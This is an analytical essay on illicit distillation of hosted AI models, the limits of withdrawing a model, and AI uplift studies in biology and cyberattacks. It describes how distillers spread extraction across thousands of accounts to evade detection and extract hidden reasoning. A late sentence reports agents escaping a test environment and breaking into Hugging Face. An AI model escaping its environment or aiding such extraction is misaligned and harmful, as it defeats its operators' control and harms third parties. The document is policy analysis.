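Anthropic notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A developer that withdrew the original model could also withdraw these versions, but it could not withdraw a distilled model that belonged to a competitor.

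### How one model learns from another

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before choosing each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. In the classic form of distillation, the developer has the teacher's full list of probabilities and adjusts the student's weights until the student's list resembles it. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

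KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) log [T(v) / S(v)],

where T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum runs over all tokens. Training reduces this number across millions of positions in many texts. It reaches zero only when the two lists are identical.

Suppose the text so far is "Take the tablets with". The teacher gives "water" a probability of 0.70, "food" 0.25 and "milk" 0.05, while the untrained student gives them 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The divergence is about 0.20, and training lowers it by raising the student's probability for "water" and lowering the other two. The student also learns that "food" is a reasonable alternative and "milk" a poor one, which it could not learn from a single answer.

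A hosted model's interface usually returns only text, so an outsider sees the word "water" but not the 0.70 behind it. The outsider can still collect many answers and train the student to make each of them more likely, by maximising

log S(y | x) = Σ log S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, y is the teacher's answer and yₜ is its t-th token.

Hiding the probabilities protects the teacher less than one might expect, because the outsider can estimate them from repeated answers. If the outsider asked the same question 1,000 times, about 700 answers would be "water", 250 "food" and 50 "milk". A student with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 makes those answers most likely. In general, the average of −log S(y | x) over the teacher's answers equals the divergence plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. Both methods therefore have the same optimal student, but the text-only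 method needs more samples.

A developer can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes its own answers, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and the scores become the reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way. The method can work even when the teacher's answers are hard to imitate, since the student only has to find answers that the teacher rates highly.

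Withdrawing a teacher model disrupts training that uses it as a grader much more than training on its saved answers. A developer can keep using saved answers for years. But in reinforcement learning, the student keeps producing new answers, so the grader has to be available until training ends. A developer that has saved enough of the teacher's grades could use them to train a replacement grader.

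### Collecting the answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek mostly targeted reasoning and grading, while the other two concentrated on coding and using software tools. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

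Further accusations followed. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* gives Anthropic's figures for a six-week campaign by Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* covers OpenAI's 30 September disclosure of attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The article also summarises a September report in which Anthropic accused Moonshot of relaying customers' requests to Claude.

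| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported February 2026 | 16.5 million | 24,000 | Nearly 700 | Not published |
| Alibaba, 2026 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | About 1,150 | Six weeks |
| Moonshot's relay, reported September 2026 | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 | Ten days |
| Extraction attempts at OpenAI, July 2026 | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 | Two days |

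Alibaba's accounts averaged about 27 exchanges a day, and a programmer at work could easily send more. A daily limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped many paying customers. Some accounts were used more heavily, however. Moonshot made its 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, according to Anthropic, or several thousand each, and a limit might have caught some of those.

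A tighter limit mostly increases the number of accounts a distiller needs. If each account costs five dollars (an invented price), 24,000 accounts cost $120,000. If each account were limited to 100 exchanges in total, the same 16.5 million exchanges would require 165,000 accounts, which would cost about $830,000. The added expense would be a nuisance for a company training a frontier model but would probably not stop it.

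Providers are more likely to detect people collecting outputs to train another model if they look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt looks ordinary on its own but becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of near-copies.

Detecting a distillation campaign early may not prevent the student model's release. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model, and observed it through to the model's launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

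Even a quick withdrawal may come too late to prevent large-scale distillation. Alibaba's campaign averaged about 690,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, a distiller could have collected about two million exchanges in the three days before Anthropic switched Fable 5 off in June. This is more than half the number Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February and 13 times the number it attributed to DeepSeek. Nobody has shown that anyone did this, but a competitor with accounts already open could have.

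In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI took up the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They allege that six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

The advisory contains at least one mistake. It states that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic's snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 dates from that September, so neither could have helped to train R1, which the advisory itself dates to early 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download,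 so Moonshot would not have needed fraudulent accounts to use it. These problems don't make the general accusation false, but they are a reason to want the evidence behind the lists.

The agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. In laboratory experiments on mathematics problems, researchers changed how a model selected its words and made its reasoning much less useful for training other models, without lowering its own accuracy. In a public product, however, this would mean secretly giving some customers worse answers, which Anthropic apologised for doing with Fable 5 in June.

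### What hidden reasoning adds

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI shows users a summary and hides the full text, partly because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists extracting this reasoning among the most urgent forms of such distillation.

The campaign OpenAI described in September was an attempt to get this hidden text. It peaked on 24 and 25 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and had stopped all of it by 28 July. The company attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved was part of one operation. It also said the attempts were "not necessarily successful",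 so the 16,000 requests measure effort, not how much reasoning anyone obtained.

In November OpenAI published an experiment on how much a student model gains from a teacher model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained copies of the same pretrained model on the teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One student learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from what an ordinary user sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools.

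After this training, the student with the exact reasoning usually scored higher on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then gave both students more reinforcement learning. According to OKdiario, the student with the exact reasoning then led only at the largest computing budget tested, and the other student scored higher at smaller budgets. 新智元 specifies that the budget was for computing at the time of answering, so a larger budget let the students reason more before they answered.

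OpenAI concludes that hiding a model's reasoning may limit how much cyberattack ability a student model acquires from its outputs. The results support this weakly. They suggest that a student trained without the hidden reasoning can make up much of the difference with further training, and can outperform a student trained with it when computing power is limited. The comparison also measures only the extra value of the hidden reasoning. Anyone who can open an account can obtain whatever both students gained from ordinary answers.

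The choice of training tasks may be more troubling. The teacher model did coding and defence tasks, which its safeguards would allow, but OpenAI was concerned that the skills would carry over to attacks. If they do, a classifier that blocks every request for an exploit won't stop someone from training a capable student model on the teacher's responses to harmless requests.

OpenAI has since made the hidden reasoning much harder to extract. In its own tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, Asianet Newsable reports a fall from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. The new safeguards do not affect reasoning already extracted under the old ones.

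### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, about two weeks after Fable 5 came back from its suspension. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He described an internal Moonshot platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. CyberScoop notes that he did not explain how the government knew this. The agencies repeated the claim in their September advisory, saying that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data.

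On 21 July, the day before Kratsios spoke, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied the general charge, telling reporters that K3's gains came from a new architecture and not from copying existing models. His explanation, reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), also included a training method said to get twice the benefit from the same data. These claims could all be true, but they explain how K3 learns efficiently and leave open where some of its training data came from.

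After Kratsios's accusation, Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked on X that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his post and experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless". *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports similar doubts that Fable could have been K3's main source in so short a time.

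Xian's count leaves out the three days in June when Fable 5 was also public. With those, Moonshot had about 18 days of possible access spread over five weeks, which is far too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch. But developers usually add distilled answers late in training, when most of the model already exists, and MiniMax had needed only a day to redirect its collection to a new Claude model. It is therefore very unlikely that K3 was built mainly on Fable 5's outputs, but Moonshot could have added them late in training.

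Soon after K3's release, a screenshot spread in which the model called itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. These answers suggest that K3's training data contained a lot of Claude's text, but they do not prove that Moonshot queried Claude directly, because a model can also pick up the name from web pages that quote Claude.

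Researchers in Germany and elsewhere also compared K3's answers with the hidden reasoning of American models. For some prompts, they found striking similarities to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. A DeepSeek model and an American open-weight model showed no such similarity to Opus, which makes it less likely that all reasoning models sound alike. But the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

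Neither finding points to Fable 5 in particular. K3 could have learned to call itself Claude from any of several earlier versions. If Anthropic's February report is right, Moonshot had been collecting answers from those versions for months. OpenAI's evidence does not help much either, because its July peak came about a week after K3's launch, too late to have shaped the version people were already using.

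Almost everyone in the argument has something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Moonshot, and both want tighter export controls. Anthropic wrote in February that distillation "reinforce[s] the rationale" for restricting chips, and OpenAI endorsed three bills in a November post, according to 新智元. The White House made its accusation the day after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions for stolen technology, and that possibility gave Moonshot a strong reason to deny everything. Mark Zuckerberg, who defended distillation that summer as a principle of open-source AI, runs a company that publishes open-weight models.

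Dean Ball accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance. His view deserves more weight because it went against his interest: he worked for OpenAI by then and attacked K3 on other grounds. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

On the public evidence, K3 probably learned something from American models, particularly Claude. The claim that it was trained on Fable 5's answers remains unproven. That is the claim that matters for judging the June suspension, because only Fable 5's answers could have preserved its abilities after it was withdrawn.

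Whether distillation is theft is a separate argument. Shen cites experts who point out that a model's output has no copyright. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the American companies considered the campaigns a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. CyberScoop notes that these companies built their own models largely from other people's writing, usually without asking. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says that distillation is standard practice in the industry and that using closed models for it has long been a grey area. It quotes Elon Musk, who answered "Generally AI companies distill" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

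### What a student inherits

Early experiments suggested that models trained on another model's outputs learned to sound like it without becoming much more capable. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and the models learned its fluent, confident style better than its accuracy. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but on tasks that the training data barely covered, the models had closed little or none of the gap.

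That warning was fair for the imitation models of 2023, but the scale has since grown. Those models had at most 13 billion parameters and learned from at most 150 million tokens, whereas K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and the American agencies describe billions of extracted tokens. Gudibande and colleagues expected that far more data or a stronger starting model could close the gap.

Written reasoning has also proved much better training material than answers alone. In January 2025 DeepSeek released small and medium-sized models that it had trained on the reasoning of its own R1 model, without reinforcement learning, and they were among the best of their size. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use all of its reasoning, so this result is closer to an upper limit for outsiders than to a typical outcome.

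The Frontier Model Forum says that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much computing power it has for training. A company with a strong model and ample computing power can use a few million answers to make real improvements in a particular skill, while a hobbyist with the same answers and a weak model may get little more than a change of tone. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign gained.

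A model trained on a withdrawn model's outputs is less likely to inherit its safeguards than its skills. Ordinary answers don't contain what the new model would need to reproduce the original's classifiers or routing. Refusals are text, so the new model could learn them, but a developer collecting useful answers on coding or mathematics will receive few refusals and has little reason to keep them.

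Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that illicitly distilled models will probably lack protections, which is plausible but also supports their case for stopping competitors. Whether a distilled model has protections depends largely on what its developer wants. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write harmless replacements for politically sensitive queries, probably to train its own models to steer away from topics that China censors. A developer could use the same method to train a model to refuse requests for malware.

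The teacher's safeguards can also limit what a distiller obtains. Fable 5 initially blocked biology, so a company collecting its answers in June would have captured a good deal of its programming ability and almost none of its knowledge of virology. This is an overlooked advantage of restricting a model from the first day, since distillers would already have the answers if the restriction were added in the second month.

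### When the student's weights are public

A student model that its developer only hosts can still be withdrawn in principle, but not by the teacher model's developer. If MiniMax kept its model on its own servers, MiniMax could withdraw it, or the Chinese government could order MiniMax to, but Anthropic could only ask.

Nobody can withdraw a student model once its developer has published the weights. Moonshot planned to release the full weights of K3 on 27 July, less than four weeks after Fable 5 returned to service. If K3 was trained on Claude's outputs, no measure available to a hosted provider, from changing a system prompt to shutting a model down, can now affect what K3 learned from them.

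Distillation therefore amounts to a partial, indirect open release of a hosted model without its developer's consent. American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights from theft, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observes that distillation bypasses those defences. The distiller needs only the model outputs that the company sells to every customer. Distillation copies a model less completely than theft does, because the student is a different model with its own gaps, but the result is just as permanent.

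Developers can also train further models on the outputs of a model that was itself trained this way. Interconnects reports that Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models. If those Chinese models had been trained on Claude's outputs, Nvidia's models would have acquired some of Claude's behaviour indirectly. Anthropic would have no record of this, because Nvidia would never have sent Claude a request. With each generation, the origin of a behaviour gets harder to trace, and any correction would have to reach more developers.

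Governments can punish the company that trained the student model. Bessent said the administration would consider sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. Just Security proposes starting with that list and escalating to a full asset freeze if the company does not change its conduct. Such penalties might discourage the next campaign by making chips harder to buy. They would not delete downloaded copies of K3, and the administration threatened Moonshot only after the company had announced the release.

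### How long the lead would have lasted

Some of the capabilities copied through distillation would soon have become available anyway. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models match closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute put the gap at six to ten months. Just Security gives an average lag of about seven months for Chinese models since 2023.

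The lag limits how much a withdrawal can achieve. Suppose criminals would use a hosted model to do the same amount of harm every month for a year, and no other model could help them until an open-weight one caught up. If the provider withdraws its model on the day of release and the lag is L months, the criminals lose L months out of 12. The share of harm avoided, 1 − R/F, is then simply

L / 12.

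With a lag of seven months, the withdrawal avoids 58 per cent of the year's harm. If distillation shortens the lag to four months, the withdrawal avoids only 33 per cent. Of the remaining 67 per cent, 25 percentage points are due to the copying and 42 to the ordinary progress of open-weight models.

On the same assumptions, a delayed withdrawal avoids much less harm. If the provider withdraws the model three months after release and the lag is four months, only one month of its lead remains, so the withdrawal avoids 8 per cent of the following year's harm.

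The institute's estimate can't show how much open-weight models would have caught up without distillation, because it compares existing models, and developers may have made today's open-weight models partly by distilling closed ones. Without distillation, the gap might be eight months or twelve. The gap narrowed while the reported campaigns grew, as we would expect if distillation helped, but other causes could also have narrowed it. Chinese developers were improving their architectures over the same period, and Kratsios alleges that Moonshot obtained advanced Nvidia servers.

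An average lag may also be a poor estimate of the lag in the specific ability that led to a withdrawal. Moonshot says K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though it beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests, including some programming tests. Open-weight models could catch up sooner in the skills that distillers pursue most. The reported campaigns concentrated on coding and tool use, both useful for breaking into computers. The lead might last longer in biology, where Fable 5's answers were mostly unavailable at launch.

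## What users have learned, and whether dangerous help needs continued access

People keep what they have learned from a hosted model's answers after the provider withdraws the model. This matters most when someone has used the model to prepare an attack. Withdrawal may stop an attacker who needs the model's help every day for months, but it comes too late if a single answer was enough.

### Facts, coaching and work

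Sometimes a user needs only one fact from a model. A mechanic restoring an old motorcycle may know everything about the job except which modern part replaces a discontinued one. Once the model has named the part, the mechanic no longer needs the model.

Coaching takes longer. An amateur rebuilding the same engine makes a mistake, describes the resulting noise to the model, tries the suggested fix and makes a different mistake. If the provider withdraws the model after the third failure, the amateur keeps whatever they learned but has to deal with the fourth without its help.

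A model can also do the work itself, for example by writing and running the software that controls the engine. The user may learn nothing from this. After a withdrawal, the finished software still runs, but the user can't get the model to write more.

Users may lack information even when it is public. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, sees a "stark qualitative difference" between getting all the information in one answer and hunting for the pieces yourself, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. As with a single fact, a user who saves such an answer can keep using it after the model is withdrawn.

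### A task with five steps

Suppose a task has five steps and a person must succeed at all of them. If the steps are independent, so that succeeding at one doesn't change the odds at another, the chance of finishing is the product

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

The numbers below are invented.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Novice: 0.5 at every step | 3% |
| Novice with one step raised to 0.9 | 6% |
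| Novice with every step raised to 0.9 | 59% |
| Specialist: 0.9 at four steps, 0.05 at the other | 3% |
| Specialist with the weak step raised to 0.9 | 59% |

The novice and the specialist both start with a 3 per cent chance of finishing. One good answer raises the specialist's chance to 59 per cent, but the novice needs help with everything. So a few queries can make someone dangerous only if a single obstacle was stopping them.

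Withdrawing the model also affects the novice and the specialist differently. If the provider withdraws it after the novice has completed two of the five steps, and the coaching left no lasting skill, the novice's chance of completing the remaining three falls from 73 per cent (0.9³) to 12.5 per cent (0.5³). This avoids 83 per cent of the expected harm. Withdrawal after four steps avoids 44 per cent. If the specialist already has the missing answer, withdrawal avoids none of the expected harm.

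The calculation allows only one attempt at each step. Someone who can try each step three times, with a 50 per cent chance of success each time, gets through a step with probability 1 − 0.5³ and finishes all five 51 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts can then help almost as much as coaching. But this holds only if the attempts are independent, and they aren't when a beginner keeps making the same unnoticed mistake, which a good coach can find.

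### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on coaching comes from a randomised trial run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They were given tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials.

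The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

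Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each, so the second group could use the models for up to 156 hours over eight weeks. That group could not use them at home, and the rules barred both groups from studying the tasks between sessions.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. The figures for individual tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

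| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the model group succeeded at this task, compared with 63 per cent of the internet group. That difference is statistically significant, but the team made several comparisons and did not adjust for their number.

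After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access may therefore have somewhat reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

The trial can't rule out a useful effect. The team had planned for completion rates of 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. The actual rates were far lower, so the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But the result counts against the largest effects people had feared. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12 and 27 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

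Uplift also limits how much a withdrawal can achieve. If a model multiplies someone's chance of success by u, then withdrawing it before they start avoids a share

1 − 1/u

of the harm, provided they find no substitute. With u at 1.42, the unrounded estimate, this is 30 per cent. At the top of the interval it is 62 per cent. At the bottom it is below zero, since the person would do better without the model.

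### Whether the steps are independent

Active Site explains the low completion rate by multiplying the chances of completing each of the three core tasks. The trial's figures contradict this. For the internet group, the product is 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12, or about 1.2 per cent, but 6.6 per cent completed all three. For the model group, the product is 2 per cent, but 5.2 per cent completed all three.

Part of the gap comes from the trial's rule that participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce virus, so anyone who produced virus had already passed the first core task. Leaving that task out of the product gives 2.2 per cent for the internet group and 2.9 per cent for the model group, both still too low.

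The rest probably comes from differences between people, since someone who is careful, quick to learn or good at following instructions has an advantage at every step. Of the nine people who made up the 12 per cent of the internet group, five also assembled the DNA correctly, compared with 18 per cent of the whole group. The team had expected some of this when planning the trial. It assumed that people who succeeded at growing cells would be more likely to succeed at producing virus, which raised its forecast for the internet group from 13 to 19 per cent.

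The five-step model gives different results when people's abilities differ. Suppose half of a group has an 80 per cent chance of success at each step and the other half has a 20 per cent chance. The average chance at each step is still 50 per cent, but 16 per cent of the group now completes all five steps, nearly all of them from the half with the higher chance. Raising one step to 90 per cent for everybody increases this only to 18.5 per cent, while raising every step to 90 per cent still gives 59 per cent.

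The independent model therefore underestimates how many novices would succeed without help and overestimates how much they would gain from a single answer, but its estimate for the specialist with one weak step is unaffected.

### Whether heavier use brought more success

The participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the 37 sessions that people attended on average. Some barely used the models.

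If success depended on continued coaching, we might expect the heaviest users to do best. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in growing cells, the only core task with enough successes to analyse. Heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. They take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success, though the interval is too wide to rule out a strong one.

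The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, presents contrary evidence. In the institute's internal studies, novices who consulted the model more during hard laboratory tasks were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no figures for this, so the finding is hard to compare with the trial results.

Neither finding shows what would happen if a provider withdrew the model, because the researchers did not decide who used it heavily. Heavy use could make the model look less useful than it is if people ask more questions when they are stuck, or more useful if enthusiastic people both ask more and work harder. A direct test would give everyone a model for a few weeks and then take it away from a random half. In the Cambridge trial, the model group kept its access to the end.

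The trial suggests that the models helped people get started. More people in the model group than in the internet group started each task, and a larger share reached each of the 22 stages the team tracked except the final stage of assembling DNA. The model group also requested its first materials for DNA assembly sooner, though it got the list right at about the same rate. A user can write down most help with getting started, so someone who lost the model in the third week might already have had much of its benefit.

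The participants' opinions are consistent with this. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to models came to think less of the help they were getting, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Long coaching also gives the provider more time to notice. Suppose each request has a 0.5 per cent chance of leading investigators to the user. Someone who asks five questions then has about a 2 per cent chance of being discovered, while someone who sends 850 prompts has about a 99 per cent chance. Real requests are not independent, and many questions about growing cells look like any student's, but the provider still has far more chances to stop someone who needs long coaching.

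### Uplift on paper and among experts

Models have given people much more help with written and computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. According to the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts who used frontier models to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible plan, compared with people using only the internet. For illustration, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54 per cent of the model group did.

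*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on biology problems that need no laboratory. Ten people without a scientific background worked through multiple-choice and written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience mostly did one long computing task each. Overall, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Some participants had experience testing or prompting language models, so they may have benefited more than a typical novice would.

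Withdrawing a model does not take away the written plans users have already made with its help. In the trials, the largest effects came from help of this kind, which users keep after losing access. The effect of practical coaching, which withdrawal would interrupt, was modest and uncertain. A user with a feasible plan is still far from producing a virus, as the low completion rates in the Cambridge trial show.

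People using a model sometimes do worse than the model would alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices using models 28 per cent, and recent models working alone 55 to 61 per cent. Someone who relied more on the model might therefore get better results, but would also lose more if the provider withdrew it.

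Developers have mostly tested experts on written tasks. In Anthropic's 33-participant trial of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone. None of their plans was fully workable. An earlier OpenAI study, from January 2024, tested 50 such experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

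These results fit the review's argument that people with some training may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Experts in a neighbouring field could use a model to get the knowledge their own field doesn't cover. Experts in the subject itself are more likely to work faster and get help with troubleshooting than to gain a basic ability they lacked.

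These trials measured uplift while participants still had the model. What people can do afterwards is a separate question.

### What pupils kept when access ended

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on generative AI and mathematics learning, run in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The experiment covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

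One group of pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a second used a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers, and a third practised without AI. Every pupil then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the third group.

| Practised with | Practice problems solved | Later test |
|---|---|---|
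| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | No difference |

The researchers suggest that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", getting through the exercises without learning to do them. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

This is encouraging for anyone who may need to withdraw a model. Even the tutor, which more than doubled pupils' performance during practice, gave them no advantage once it was gone. If the same is true of a novice attempting something dangerous, impressive results with the model would be a poor guide to what the novice can do after losing it.

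But the comparison has limits. The pupils scored 17 per cent lower than classmates who had practised on their own for the same hours, which doesn't mean they knew less than when they started. A would-be attacker who would never have studied biology without a model can still gain from learning inefficiently. The pupils also took the test unaided, whereas an attacker can look things up. And six hours of compulsory mathematics may be a poor guide to months of work by someone with a strong motive.

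### Cyberattacks

Computer crime needs no laboratory skill, so a model can do much more of the work itself. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude carried out most of the hands-on intrusion, and the operators needed it at nearly every stage. The hacker who attacked European parties and media in spring 2026 ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, which suggests he still found the model useful throughout that time. Losing access would have interrupted both campaigns, at least until the attackers found another account or model.

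Other criminals want a product they can keep. Most of the accounts in Anthropic's study of banned cyber offenders had used AI to write malware, and a finished program keeps working after a ban. These cases don't show what proportion of attackers depend on continued access, because the provider can usually see only what attackers do while they have access.

Malware loses value as defenders learn to recognise it. Suppose a program breaks into 100 networks in its first month and the number then halves each month, but a criminal with access to a model can update the program to keep the number at 100. Over six months, the program would break into 197 networks without updates and 600 with them. Withdrawing the model after the first version is finished would therefore prevent 67 per cent of the break-ins, as long as the criminal can't update the program without it.

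Models have also become able to complete longer tasks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that in early 2023 they could complete cyber tasks that would take an expert less than ten minutes, and that by mid-2025 they could complete tasks that would take an expert over an hour. They still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Of the first three targets in a simulated network of nine, they increasingly managed the easiest but rarely the other two.

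In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face without a person directing each step. Attackers who can delegate a whole intrusion to a model have little reason to learn how to carry one out. They may therefore become more dangerous while they have access to a model, but less able to carry out attacks when they lose it.

### The argument from tacit skill

The argument that people would need long access to a model to do dangerous biology rests on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily get from a text. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, points out in the Hindustan Times article that producing a deadly virus takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells. According to the article, a textbook alone can't teach the essential skill of working out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the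 next one.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise says that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. Staff with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a test protein, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. But Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies were very small, short or both, and the small ones had at most ten participants. Such studies can show where novices get stuck but can't measure uplift reliably.

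If skill comes only from repeated failure, a novice needs the model's help for months, which gives the provider time to withdraw it. But withdrawal reduces the danger only if that help works. If text can't teach someone to handle living cells, the model was contributing little, and withdrawing it will leave the novice about as capable as before. The need for tacit skill may still limit the danger, but that protection doesn't come from withdrawing the model.

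The first reply is that the models in the 2025 trial gave poor guidance. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. For example, one recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave wrong answers that looked plausible.

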